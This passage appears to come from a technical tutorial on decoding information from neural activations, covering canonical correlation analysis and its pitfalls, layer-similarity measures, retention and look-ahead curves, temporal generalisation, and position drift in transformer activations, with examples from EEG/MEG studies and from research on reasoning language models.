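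2. Form the cross-covariance of the whitened data, $K = \Sigma_{xx}^{-1/2}\, \Sigma_{xy}\, \Sigma_{yy}^{-1/2}$. Because every whitened coordinate has variance 1, each entry of $K$ is an ordinary correlation between one activation coordinate and one target entry.
3. Take the singular value decomposition $K = U R V^\top$. The columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the columns of $V$. The diagonal of $R$ holds the singular values $\rho_1 \geq \rho_2 \geq \dots \geq 0$.
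4. Read off the results. The singular values are the canonical correlations. The weights for the original coordinates are $a_i = \Sigma_{xx}^{-1/2} u_i$ and $b_i = \Sigma_{yy}^{-1/2} v_i$, where $u_i$ and $v_i$ are the $i$-th columns of $U$ and $V$.

The third step works because, in whitened coordinates, the correlation is $u^\top K v$ for unit vectors $u$ and $v$. Its largest value is the first singular value of $K$, reached at $u_1$ and $v_1$. Among directions perpendicular to those, the largest value is $\rho_2$, and so on. The number of canonical correlations is at most the smaller of $p$ and $q$, so three bracket depths give at most three.

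Here is an example with two activation coordinates and two targets, the depth of round brackets and the depth of curly brackets. Suppose that all four variables are already whitened and that

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

No single coordinate correlates with a single depth above 0.5. Weighting both coordinates and both depths equally, with $u = v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, gives a correlation of $(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.5)/2 = 0.8$. Using opposite signs, $u = v = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, gives $(0.5 - 0.3 - 0.3 + 0.5)/2 = 0.2$. These are the two canonical correlations, so the activations carry the total depth much more accurately than the difference between the depths.

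A separate regression for either depth would reach a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.3^2} \approx 0.58$. CCA doesn't extract more information than the two regressions, though, because adding their estimates gives $0.8(x_1 + x_2)$, which also correlates at 0.8 with the total depth. Scoring the regressions one depth at a time misses this correlation.

CCA can also decode the original targets. If we keep all components and use no penalty, it gives the same estimates as separate regressions. In the example, keeping only the first component changes the estimate of round-bracket depth from $0.5x_1 + 0.3x_2$ to $0.4x_1 + 0.4x_2$ and lowers the variance explained from 0.34 to 0.32. Dropping a weak component reduces the variance explained only slightly, and on real data it can improve the held-out score, because a weak component is often mostly noise.

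### A single target gives multiple regression

If the target has only one dimension, $\Sigma_{yy}$ is a single variance $\sigma^2$ and $K$ is a single column, $\Sigma_{xx}^{-1/2}\Sigma_{xy}/\sigma$. A single column has one singular value, its length, and $u$ points along it. Converting back to the original coordinates gives

$$a \propto \Sigma_{xx}^{-1} \Sigma_{xy}$$

This is the ridge formula with $\lambda = 0$, apart from the overall scale. The canonical correlation is the correlation between the regression's estimates and the target on the data used for fitting.

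We can check this on the earlier example, where the two coordinates equal $s + n$ and $n$. $\Sigma_{xx}$ has rows $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$, and the covariances with the target $s$ are $(1, 0)$. Multiplying them by the inverse of $\Sigma_{xx}$, whose rows are $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 2)$, gives the weights $(1, -1)$, the same as before. So CCA adds nothing for a single target. It also does not determine the scale, so to get actual bracket counts we have to fit a scale and an offset afterwards.

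### Perfect correlations from noise

CCA overfits more easily than regression because it fits weights to the targets as well as the activations. With $n$ tokens, each centred column of $X$ or $Y$ is a vector in a space of $n - 1$ dimensions. If $p$ is at least $n - 1$, the columns of $X$ generally span the entire space, and every canonical correlation on the training data is exactly 1, whatever the targets are.

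Unrelated data can produce perfect canonical correlations even when $n$ is larger than both $p$ and $q$. The activations span a $p$-dimensional part of an $(n - 1)$-dimensional space, and the targets span a $q$-dimensional part. If $p + q$ exceeds $n - 1$, the two parts must overlap, and the correlation along any shared direction is 1. For example, if two unrelated sets of 768 coordinates, the width of GPT-2 small, are compared on 1,000 tokens, at least $768 + 768 - 999 = 537$ of the 768 canonical correlations will equal 1.

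With more data the correlations fall, but slowly. For independent samples of Gaussian noise and $p + q < n$, the largest one is roughly

$$\rho_1 \approx \sqrt{\frac{p}{n}\Bigl(1 - \frac{q}{n}\Bigr)} + \sqrt{\frac{q}{n}\Bigl(1 - \frac{p}{n}\Bigr)}$$

With 10,000 samples, the largest canonical correlation between two unrelated sets of 768 coordinates is 0.53 by chance, and with 100,000 it is still 0.17. A target with few dimensions is much safer. With three bracket depths on one side and 10,000 samples, the chance correlation is about 0.29, hardly more than the 0.28 from using regression to predict a single noise target. These figures assume independent samples, but tokens from the same passage resemble one another, so chance correlations in real data are higher.

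### Choices in fitting

Reducing the activations to their leading principal components lowers $p$. It also makes whitening trivial, because principal components are uncorrelated and only need dividing by their standard deviations. But it may discard the quantity of interest if that quantity lies in directions with little variance, as the beliefs partly did in the middle layers of Dai and colleagues' model.

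Alternatively, regularised CCA adds a penalty, replacing $\Sigma_{xx}$ with $\Sigma_{xx} + \lambda_x I$ and $\Sigma_{yy}$ with $\Sigma_{yy} + \lambda_y I$ before taking the inverse square roots. As in ridge regression, the penalty mostly limits the influence of directions with little variance, which whitening would otherwise scale up to match the rest. If both penalties are very large, whitening has almost no effect and the method finds the directions with the largest covariance instead of the largest correlation, as a version of partial least squares does. With a penalty, the singular values of $K$ are no longer correlations, so the researcher has to compute the correlations directly from the weighted sums.

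The researcher scores each component separately by fitting $a_i$ and $b_i$ on the training documents, applying them to the test documents, and correlating the two resulting series. A component with a training correlation of 0.6 may score 0.05 on the test documents, and the third component may score higher than the second. Scores can also be negative, and the researcher should keep the sign, because taking absolute values would make noise look like success.

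How many components should one keep? The safest rule is to keep those whose held-out correlations are higher than chance would produce. Morcos and colleagues also describe an older method, Bartlett's test, which needs only the training correlations. With $c$ the smaller of $p$ and $q$, it computes

$$T_k = -\Bigl(n - k - \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q + 1) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{\rho_i^2}\Bigr) \ln \prod_{i=k+1}^{c} (1 - \rho_i^2)$$

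If only the first $k$ population correlations are nonzero, $T_k$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $(p-k)(q-k)$ degrees of freedom. They didn't use this test themselves because repeating it for each $k$ takes a lot of computation.

A worse problem for tokens is that the test treats every row as independent evidence. Suppose the correlations of 0.8 and 0.2 in the example come from 50 tokens. Then $T_1$ is 1.96, well short of the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level, so the second component looks like noise. Copying every row once leaves the correlations unchanged but raises $n$ to 100 and $T_1$ to 4.00, which passes. Neighbouring tokens aren't exact copies, but they cause a milder version of the same effect.

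### Class labels as a target

*Hidden State Variability of Pretrained Language Models Can Guide Computation Reduction* (Xie, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) used regularised CCA to find which layers of RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer transformer, are already well suited to a classification task, such as judging whether a film review is positive. Unlike GPT-2, RoBERTa lets each position draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones. The paper averaged the activations over all tokens of a text, so its results apply to whole texts and not individual time steps.

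They represented each label as a one-hot vector, which has a 1 in the entry for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. They divided the texts into ten parts, fitted the CCA weights on eight, chose the two penalties on the ninth, and computed the score on the tenth. For comparison, they trained a small classifier on each layer's averaged activations. On each of the six tasks, the correlation between the CCA score and the classifier's performance across the 24 layers was between 0.93 and 0.99. Performance tended to be best in the middle layers, from about the tenth to the fifteenth.

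This agreement is a good sign for CCA as a quick way to rank layers, but it is less surprising than it looks because five of the six tasks have only two classes. The entries of a one-hot vector always add up to 1, so a two-class label has just one dimension after centring, and CCA reduces to a regression on the label. That regression should rank the layers much as a small classifier reading the same vectors would.

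The same constraint affects how one counts components. The last canonical correlation has to be close to zero because one direction of the label vectors has no variance. Xie and colleagues left it out of their average on the assumption that it measures noise, and they took its values of around 0.01 as confirmation, but those values follow from the missing variance. Without a penalty, $\Sigma_{yy}$ would also have no inverse. The beliefs in the hidden Markov experiments also add up to 1, so a researcher applying CCA to them should drop one entry or add a penalty.

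Xie and colleagues preferred their own measure, which compares how much activations vary within a class with how much they vary between classes. It tracked the classifier's performance slightly less well than CCA did, but it has no penalties to tune.

### Why slow components come first

de Cheveigné, Wong and colleagues (2018), in *Decoding the auditory brain with canonical component analysis*, brought CCA to the problem of relating continuous sound to brain responses. (Canonical component analysis is another name for the same method.) Earlier approaches transformed only one side, predicting the response from the sound or the sound from the response. CCA transforms both. It removes variation in the brain signal that has nothing to do with the sound, and also features of the sound that don't affect the brain. They obtained significantly higher correlations than with the one-sided methods.

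Part of that gain arises because CCA can choose an easier target. In the bracket example, the same activations gave 0.8 for the total and 0.58 for a single depth. Classifiers built on the CCA results also did better, which is more convincing, since changing the target doesn't by itself raise a classification score. CCA results are also harder to interpret. *Articulatory timing and form support distinct neural benefits during audiovisual speech*, an EEG study, uses encoding models where the researchers want a result they can interpret biologically, and CCA where they need more sensitivity to several stimulus variables at once.

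Letting CCA choose the target also tends to produce slow components. *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues, 2026) cites de Cheveigné's work for the finding that CCA models tend to favour very low frequencies, and attributes this to autocorrelation. A slow signal changes so little from one moment to the next that matching it requires getting only a few things right. In the extreme case of a single sine wave, only the phase has to be correct.

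Their EEG data include an example, though it comes from ordinary linear decoders rather than CCA. Of eight features of a story that 121 people listened to, the loudness contour filtered to 1–1.1 Hz was among the best reconstructed, even though that narrow band carries almost no information about the speech. A regression decoder reconstructs such a target only if a researcher supplies it, but CCA can find one whenever some weighted sum of the target's entries varies slowly. If those entries include the same quantity at several lags, the weights can also form a moving average, creating a slow signal that wasn't there before.

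Chance adds to the effect, because unrelated signals tend to correlate more strongly when they change slowly. Two unrelated signals of 10,000 time steps will typically have a correlation within about 0.01 of zero if each value is independent of the one before. If each value instead correlates at 0.99 with the one before, the typical size is about 0.10. CCA picks out the highest correlations in the training data, so slow combinations have an advantage even when no real relation exists.

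The target for a language model might be a vector describing the meaning of the current word, with some entries that reflect the topic and others the part of speech. The topic may stay the same for a whole page, while the part of speech changes at almost every token. If CCA ranks the topic first, the model may well represent it more faithfully, but the ranking alone is weak evidence. Holding out documents removes accidental matches specific to the training texts, but not trends that all documents share. For example, the number of characters introduced so far rises through every story, and activations also contain information about position. The first canonical component could link that count to position even on unseen stories, whether or not the model counts characters.

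### Comparing two sets of activations

The same calculation works when $Y$ holds activations from another layer, model or time step instead of a target, but the interpretation changes. Decoding relates activations to something the researcher already knows. A high correlation between two sets of activations shows that they share information in a linear form, but doesn't identify that information. It could be the topic, the position in the text or the current word.

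CCA suits this comparison because its result stays the same under any invertible linear change of coordinates on either side. Two networks that learn the same task from different random starting weights have no matching coordinates, and even within a residual stream the axes are arbitrary. Comparing vectors entry by entry would miss the similarity between representations that differ only by a rotation.

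*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) turned CCA into a general tool for comparing layers and networks. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis first reduces each set of activations to its directions of greatest variance, then applies CCA. The similarity is the average of the canonical correlations. One of its first uses was to compare layers during training with their final form, and the lower layers converged first.

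Averaging the canonical correlations gives every component the same weight, however little of the activations it accounts for. Morcos and colleagues found this to be a problem in image classifiers and recurrent language models, where many canonical correlations with the final network were still changing well after performance had levelled off. They compared the 100 directions that had settled best by halfway through training with the 100 that had settled worst. The first group stayed stable while the second kept varying, so the researchers regard the second group as noise that the network doesn't need.

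Their remedy was projection-weighted CCA. Let $z_j$ be the series of values of coordinate $j$ in the first set, and let $h_i$ be the $i$-th canonical component of that set, scaled to unit length. Each component gets a weight according to how much of the original activations it accounts for:

$$\tilde{\alpha}_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, z_j \rangle|, \qquad \text{similarity} = \frac{\sum_i \tilde{\alpha}_i\, \rho_i}{\sum_i \tilde{\alpha}_i}$$

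The weights come from the first set only, so swapping the two sets can change the answer.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) does without whitening. Its linear version is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\lVert \Sigma_{xy} \rVert_F^2}{\lVert \Sigma_{xx} \rVert_F\, \lVert \Sigma_{yy} \rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. It has no matrix to invert, so it doesn't jump to 1 when there are fewer samples than dimensions, although small samples still push it upwards. Rotating either set or multiplying it by a constant leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching one direction does not.

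The measures can give very different results. For example, two sets might each have two uncorrelated coordinates. Between the two sets, the first coordinates match perfectly and have a standard deviation of 9, while the second coordinates are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 1.

| Measure | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Average canonical correlation | 0.5 |
| SVCCA | 0.5 or 1 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 0.9 |
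| Linear CKA | 0.9998 |

The SVCCA score depends on whether its cutoff removes the second coordinate, which has about 1% of the variance. The best score to use depends on whether directions with little variance matter. A few coordinates of a residual stream can vary far more than the rest, so CKA may score two layers as almost identical when only those few coordinates agree. Plain CCA has the opposite problem because it gives low-variance directions as much weight as high-variance ones.

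### Recurrent language models from one step to the next

Morcos and colleagues also compared a recurrent network's states at different time steps. They began with artificial networks that received no input and rotated their state at every step. They ran such a network 1,000 times from random starting states and compared the states at each step with those at the final step. Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance, which compare vectors directly, mostly failed to detect the relation between steps. CCA showed all the steps to be equivalent, even after they added a large nonlinear term to the update.

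They then tested language models of the time, LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) trained on news text and Wikipedia articles. They divided the text into runs of 20 tokens, collected the states at each position across all the runs, and compared each position's collection with the one from the twentieth. This time even CCA showed little similarity until the last few steps.

To test whether the changing input was responsible, they fed the networks the same token 20 times in a row. When the repetition began early in the text, the states at different steps were highly similar as measured by CCA, but not by the two simpler measures. When it began after many different tokens, the CCA similarity was much lower. The researchers concluded that the state changes nonlinearly from step to step, to an extent that depends on the tokens the network has already processed.

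For ordinary text, however, low similarity doesn't establish nonlinearity. Consider a linear network whose state is a single number. At each step it multiplies the old state by 0.8 and adds an unrelated input, scaled to keep the variance constant. The correlation between two states 19 steps apart is $0.8^{19}$, or about 0.01, because new input has replaced almost all of the old state. The repeated-token test is better evidence because it holds the input fixed. The researchers analysed only the LSTM's hidden state, but an LSTM also carries forward a second vector, the cell state, which could preserve older information for longer.

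For a transformer, low similarity between positions would mean less still, since attention can retrieve earlier information that the current state lacks.

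## Following a piece of information from one time step to the next

Morcos and colleagues compared a network's states at two time steps. This kind of comparison measures how much the states share, but doesn't identify the shared information. To follow a particular piece of information through a text, a researcher has to decode it at several time steps.

A retention curve shows how long information about a token lasts. To make one, the researcher fits a separate decoder for each lag $k$ to predict token $t$ from the activation at $t+k$, then plots the held-out score against $k$. For a look-ahead curve, the decoders instead predict token $t+k$ from the activation at $t$. A temporal generalisation matrix shows how well a decoder fitted at one time step performs at all the others.

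A probe can also target a variable that the tokens determine. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) studies a model that does part of its reasoning in vectors it never turns into words, on a task with a running value that changes as the inputs come in. At each position, the researchers fitted probes for every input token, the current value, the next value and the final answer, so one experiment tests for both retention and look-ahead.

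### Why both curves need a baseline

Neighbouring tokens carry information about one another, and this alone can produce impressive curves. Suppose a text consists of the symbols A and B, and each symbol repeats the previous one 90% of the time. Suppose also that the activation contains the current symbol and nothing else. The best guess for the symbol $k$ steps ahead is then the current symbol, and it is right with probability

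$$\frac{1 + 0.8^k}{2}$$

That gives an accuracy of 90% for the next symbol, 82% for the one after, 66% at five steps and 55% at ten. The figures for earlier symbols are the same. Accuracy stays above 50% for more than ten steps in both directions, even though this activation neither stores past symbols nor computes predictions of future ones.

The baseline for a look-ahead curve is a decoder that gets only the tokens up to $t$. In the example, it would match the activation's score at every lag. For a retention curve, the baseline decoder gets only the tokens from $t+1$ to $t+k$. In the same example, it would score 90% at every lag, better than the activation, because the symbol right after the target predicts the target best.

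A powerful enough decoder given tokens 1 to $t$ could match any look-ahead score obtained from the activation. If a simple decoder does better with the activation than with the tokens, the model has already done some of the computation needed for prediction. Models usually pick tokens partly at random when they write, which limits how well any decoder can do, because no activation can reveal the outcome of a random pick that hasn't happened yet.

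### Codes that move

A retention curve uses a new decoder at each lag, so it can show that information is still there but not whether it is still in the same form. Suppose a variable $v$ is 1 or −1 equally often, and the activation has two axes. At step 1 the activation is $(v, 0)$, at step 3 it is $(0.7v, 0.7v)$, and at step 5 it is $(0, v)$. A decoder fitted at step 1 learns to look at the sign of axis 1. At step 5 axis 1 is zero whatever the value of $v$, so the decoder gives the same answer every time and is right half the time. A decoder fitted at step 5 uses axis 2 and is always right. The temporal generalisation matrix contains all the combinations:

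| Fitted at | Tested at step 1 | Tested at step 3 | Tested at step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| step 1 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| step 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| step 5 | 50% | 100% | 100% |

The diagonal shows that the information persisted, and the 50% in the corners shows that its encoding changed. Someone with only the decoder from step 1 would have concluded that the model no longer carried $v$ by step 5. If the activation then became $(-v, 0)$ at step 9, the decoder from step 1 would score 0%, which would mean that the information is fully present with its sign reversed.

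In a matrix covering many time steps, a stable code produces a large square of high scores, while a moving code produces a band along the diagonal. A shift in the average activation can ruin the score of a decoder trained at an earlier step even if the axis stays the same, so it helps to centre each step separately before drawing conclusions. Steps also have to be comparable across passages, so researchers usually count them from an event, such as the token that introduces the variable.

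### Animacy in the human temporal lobe

Rogers, Cox and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence for a deep, distributed and dynamic code for animacy*, found a neural code in human brains that changes over time. Eight patients awaiting epilepsy surgery named line drawings of animate and inanimate things. Meanwhile, 16 to 24 electrodes recorded from the surface of the left ventral anterior temporal lobe, a region on the underside of the brain that is important for word and object meaning. The decoding target was whether the drawing showed something animate.

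The researchers divided the 1,640 milliseconds after each drawing appeared into overlapping windows of 50 milliseconds, each starting 10 milliseconds after the last. They fitted one classifier per window and tested each classifier on all 160 windows.

The classifiers beat chance on their own windows from about 200 milliseconds until the end of the recording. But a classifier fitted at 200 milliseconds worked only on windows close to its own, and as its accuracy fell, a different classifier became accurate. Classifiers fitted to later windows worked over progressively longer stretches. Neighbouring windows share 40 of their 50 milliseconds, so success on the immediate neighbours is nearly automatic. Failures on more distant windows are more informative, because the classifiers fitted to those windows could still decode the information.

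Rogers and colleagues had found the same pattern in a simulation. They trained a recurrent network to link the visual and verbal properties of 90 items, and gave their classifiers a random 15% of the units in its central layer to imitate the sparse coverage of electrodes. Classifiers trained on early time steps failed at later ones. In other simulations, where the representation moved in a straight line towards its final state, the early classifiers kept working. The researchers therefore attribute the pattern in the brain to states that follow a curved path.

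The simulated network was confusing to examine one unit at a time. Some units signalled a category throughout, some did so only briefly, some appeared to switch from one category to the other, and some showed no relation to category. Together, the units distinguished the categories from early on. Following a single neuron or a single fixed direction through a text could be confusing in the same way.

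### Apparent prediction before a word begins

Temporal generalisation also figures in a dispute about whether the brain prepares for upcoming words. Goldstein and colleagues reported in 2022 that brain activity carries information about a word up to two seconds before the listener hears it. This could be because the brain activates the word in advance, or because the current word is informative about the next one, as in the two-symbol text. In the second case, brain activity that reflects only the current word will still seem to anticipate the next. In 2025 Schönmann and colleagues found similar patterns when they predicted the acoustics of the speech instead of brain activity, even though a sound recording can't anticipate words.

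Azizpour, Westner and colleagues (2026) examined the question in *Reassessing prediction in the brain* using two data sets. In one, three people listened to about ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories during magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. In the other, nine epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes listened to a 30-minute podcast. The researchers used encoding models, which predict the brain signal rather than decode it. They fitted a ridge regression from GPT-2's activation for a word to the brain signal at each of 151 moments, from two seconds before the word's onset to two seconds after it.

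The activation predicted brain signals up to a second before the word began. To test whether earlier words were responsible, the researchers removed from each activation whatever they could predict linearly from the previous eight words. The early effect hardly changed. They then deleted repeated word pairs from the stories, which made the effect only slightly smaller. Without the researchers' later tests, these results would have looked like good evidence for prediction.

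Next they tested every regression at all 151 moments. The regression fitted at the peak of the response, about 300 milliseconds after onset, worked before onset only in a narrow window. This window could account for at most 400 milliseconds of the early effect. When they removed from the early brain signal everything the later signal could predict, this small overlap disappeared and most of the early effect remained. They concluded that the early signal is not an advance activation of the word.

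The two-axis example illustrates the weakness in that inference. A regression can fail to generalise because the encoding has changed, so the brain might predict a word in one format and respond to it in another. The journal's editors raised this possibility and rated the evidence "incomplete". In these data, the brain's response to a word it had already heard also changed form continuously, so it isn't clear which form any activation before the word should match.

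Another test by Azizpour and colleagues is less open to this objection. They took a model that already had the current word's activation, added the next word's, and fitted new weights at every moment, so a change of code couldn't hide a prediction, at least not a linear one. Adding the next word improved the model only from about 250 milliseconds after the current word's onset. Words in these stories were 230 to 240 milliseconds apart, so the listener could already hear the next word by then. But adding earlier words helped right away, which is evidence of retention.

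GPT-2's activation for a word also contains information about the words before it, so this test was repeated with vectors that depend on the word alone, and the result was the same. An earlier fMRI study had found that future words do help, but it averaged over the roughly 1.5 seconds that each scan takes, which merges the current word with several neighbours. The MEG analysis could still have missed a very weak prediction signal. The remaining early effect has no agreed explanation.

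### What attention changes

In a transformer, information about token $t$ reaches the activation at $t+5$ only if attention heads copy it there, directly or through positions in between. Each head multiplies what it copies by a learned matrix, so the information will often be encoded along different directions when it arrives. We should therefore expect the encoding to change between positions, and it is unsurprising if a decoder trained at one position fails at another.

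In a transformer, later attention heads can still read the activation at $t$, so a falling retention curve shows where copies of the information are but doesn't show whether the model can still access it. In a recurrent network, the same curve would be much stronger evidence that the information was lost, provided the decoder was flexible enough to read the full state.

We can measure what a transformer can still access by giving the decoder all the activations up to $t$. Boppana, Ma and colleagues did this in *Reasoning Theater* (2026) with DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. They gave it four-option multiple-choice questions and tried to decode its final answer from activations partway through its reasoning. Their attention probe learns how to weight each activation so far and predicts the answer from their weighted average.

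| Decoder | Accuracy, averaged over positions |
|---|---|
| Attention probe on all activations so far | 87.98% |
| Linear probe on one activation | 31.85% |
| Attention probe trained on random labels | 28.24% |

The linear probe alone would have found almost nothing. Boppana and colleagues suggest that the answer is available only at particular tokens. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) reports a result that fits this explanation. Single activations were copied from written reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately. On average, 17% of the activations from LLaMA 3.1 8B and 28% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B were each enough to recover the answer.

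A pooled probe could also combine pieces of information that the model itself hasn't combined. The researchers present the random-label result as evidence against this, but it has the same weakness as Dai and colleagues' check with shuffled beliefs, because the score on new questions would be low whether the model or the probe combined the pieces.

Adding later activations to a decoder also changes what it measures. Suppose the target is whether "bank" refers to a river or a company, and the text continues "of the river". A decoder that also receives the next three activations will do very well, even if the activation at "bank" is ambiguous. EEG decoders need later activity because the brain takes time to respond, but a transformer's activations at "bank" are final once all the layers have processed that token. Anything that later activations add comes from later tokens or from further processing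 at later positions, so the decoder measures what can be decoded later in the sequence.

### How far ahead a reasoning model's states reach

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, measured foresight in models that reason in writing before they answer. They tested Qwen3-32B and a smaller model on 12 tasks, having trained the smaller model on those same tasks. Their decoder passes one activation through a small trained network, then applies the model's own output layer to the result.

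They first computed a look-ahead curve over the next eight tokens. In the task-trained model, the correct token was among the decoder's top five candidates more than half the time for the next two tokens, and accuracy generally fell after that. Accuracy stayed high for longer on tasks such as Parity, in which the model determines whether a certain digit occurs an even or odd number of times in a list. The reasoning for these tasks follows a fixed pattern, so a decoder that used only the pattern and the last few tokens might also do well.

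The final answer was a harder target. On Parity, the prompt contains the whole list, so the answer is determined before the reasoning starts. After the task-trained model had counted the fourth-last, third-last and second-last digits, the decoder gave the correct answer probabilities of 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51, about the same as guessing (0.50). After the last digit, the probability jumped to 0.97. By then the written count contains everything needed for the answer, so the jump doesn't show that the model worked out the answer ahead of time.

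On questions that mainly test knowledge, the answer could be partly decoded from the model's activations at the first few tokens of its reasoning. Xu and colleagues found that on almost all tasks, these early guesses were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to respond without reasoning. This suggests that the early activations hold a rough impression of the answer rather than a worked-out solution.

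They also tried to decode how long the reasoning would be. This worked well for Parity, but there the reasoning gets longer as the list does, and the list's length is visible in the prompt. It worked less well for a task where the length depends on a path the model has yet to trace. *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used linear probes to decode a related quantity, the fraction of the reasoning that the model has completed. The probes could recover it to some extent, but less well in long traces. Token position alone would explain part of that result, since the fiftieth token comes early in almost any long trace.

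### When the answer becomes decodable

Boppana and colleagues tracked their attention probe's output through the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. The models answered exam questions that mostly require recall, from MMLU-Redux, and graduate-level science questions, from GPQA-Diamond. For comparison, they interrupted the reasoning and made the model answer immediately. They also had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and judge which answer the reasoning was leading to.

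On the exam questions, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, well before the reader of the text could name an answer. For one question about the phrase "New World Order", the probe was more than 90% confident as soon as the prompt ended. DeepSeek-R1 then went through all four options three times, and the probe's confidence didn't change. On the science questions, all three methods were much less accurate at first and improved gradually together. The researchers call the reasoning on the easy questions performative, because the model keeps deliberating in writing after its answer can already be decoded.

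The text reader, which sees only the preceding tokens, is a weak baseline because the researchers told it not to solve the question and to name an answer only if the reasoning leaned towards one. The gap shows that the model hadn't yet revealed its answer, but not that the activations contained more than a knowledgeable reader could infer from the question. On easy questions, such a reader would usually pick the same answer as DeepSeek-R1. The forced answers are better evidence that the model could have answered early, but they don't show that it had already decided.

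The distinction hardly matters for saving computation. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe was 95% confident cut token use on the exam questions by 68% while keeping 97% of the original accuracy.

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (Han, Kim and Jeon, 2026) examines a more specific version of the look-ahead confound. A model's reasoning often includes several candidate answers, and just before the model writes a candidate's name, its activation must contain the information needed to produce that name. If that candidate is also the final answer, a decoder will detect it whether or not the model has settled on it.

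The test used artificial logic problems with several candidate answers, and only solutions that Qwen3.5-4B got right. Sixteen tokens before the model first wrote the answer in its conclusion, a decoder applied to a single activation recovered the answer 18% of the time, which is chance level. Accuracy rose to 39% four tokens before the answer and 86% one token before, then fell back to 39% two tokens after. This pattern looks more like preparation for writing a word than like a lasting decision.

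For the decisive comparison, Han and colleagues used 353 positions where the model was about to name a wrong candidate and hadn't yet mentioned the right one. They fitted two decoders of the same kind, one for the candidate about to appear and one for the final answer.

| Model | Next candidate (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |

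The Llama figures come from 308 positions. A decoder might also miss the final answer because it isn't sensitive enough. To check this, the researchers added the correct candidate's vector to the activations. When they added it at a tenth of full strength, the Qwen decoder's score rose to 31.7%, so the decoder could detect a fairly faint signal of this form. It could still have missed an answer encoded in another form.

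The result reversed in another setting. Han and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B exam questions and used a pooled decoder like Boppana's at every point where the next option mentioned differed from the final answer. Compared with always guessing the most common letter, the decoder for the next option gained 23 percentage points and the one for the final answer gained 63. (The final answer stays the same throughout a trace while the next option keeps changing, so the two gains aren't strictly comparable.)

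They also checked whether the text could explain this. Repeating the most recently mentioned letter gained only 17.5 points for the final answer, and the decoder was already 40 points above the baseline before the model had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the decoder gave the model's own answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 12% of the time. This is the best evidence against the idea that the decoder simply works out the answer from the question, although another model might make some of the same mistakes.

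The two settings differ in the model, the task, the positions and the decoder, and any of these could have caused the reversal. One possible cause is the decoder's access to earlier activations. On a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, Han and colleagues pooled only 64 activations and got 29% accuracy a quarter of the way through the reasoning, compared with 27% for always guessing the most common letter. Boppana and colleagues pooled all activations up to the current position and averaged 64% accuracy on the same model and question set, though their average covers all positions, including the easy ones near the end.

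Han and colleagues tried to separate these factors by also using the pooled decoder on the logic problems. With Qwen3.5-4B, only 2 of the 12 decoders for the next candidate improved even on their training data, so the researchers reported no scores for that combination. The single-activation decoder had found the same kind of information almost perfectly in that model, so the failure came from the pooled decoder or its training rather than from the activations.

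## Handling activations whose statistics change along the text

A researcher who fits a single decoder across all positions of a text assumes that the activations at token 5 and token 500 have the same average, the same spread and the same relation to the target. This is usually false, so the decoder can score well or badly for reasons unrelated to the target.

A sequence is stationary if its statistics stay the same from start to end. For the activations $x_t$ of one layer, the usual definition has two conditions:

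$$\mathbb{E}[x_t] = \mu \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(x_t, x_{t-k}) = \Gamma_k \qquad \text{for every } t$$

Each average is over many passages at the same position. The first condition makes the mean the same at every position. The second makes the covariance between two activations depend only on the lag $k$, so the variance, which is the case $k = 0$, is also constant. Decoding also requires the covariance between activation and target to be the same at every position. A researcher can check all three conditions by running the language model on thousands of passages and computing the statistics at each position.

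### A correlation that comes from position alone

Suppose that in passages of 100 tokens, one activation coordinate equals the position number plus random noise, and the target equals the position number plus separate random noise. The numbers 1 to 100 have a variance of 833, and each noise has the same variance. Over all positions together, the correlation between activation and target is

$$r = \frac{833}{\sqrt{(833 + 833)(833 + 833)}} = 0.5$$

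Holding out whole passages doesn't remove the correlation, because the test passages contain the same trend. At any fixed position, the activation carries no information about the target. If we subtract each series' average at each position, only the two unrelated noises remain, and the correlation drops to zero. The number of characters introduced so far in a story is a target with this kind of trend.

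Drift can also hide a relation or reverse its sign. If the two noises correlate at −0.5 at every position, the pooled correlation is +0.25. If they correlate at +0.5 and only the activation drifts, the pooled correlation falls to 0.35.

### How much of an activation is position

Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, measured the drift in the mean by splitting each activation into four parts:

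$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all passages and positions. The position part $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average at position $t$ over all passages, minus $\mu$. The context part $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average of passage $c$ over all its positions, minus $\mu$, and the residual is what remains. (*Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) makes a similar split into a positional and a semantic vector.)

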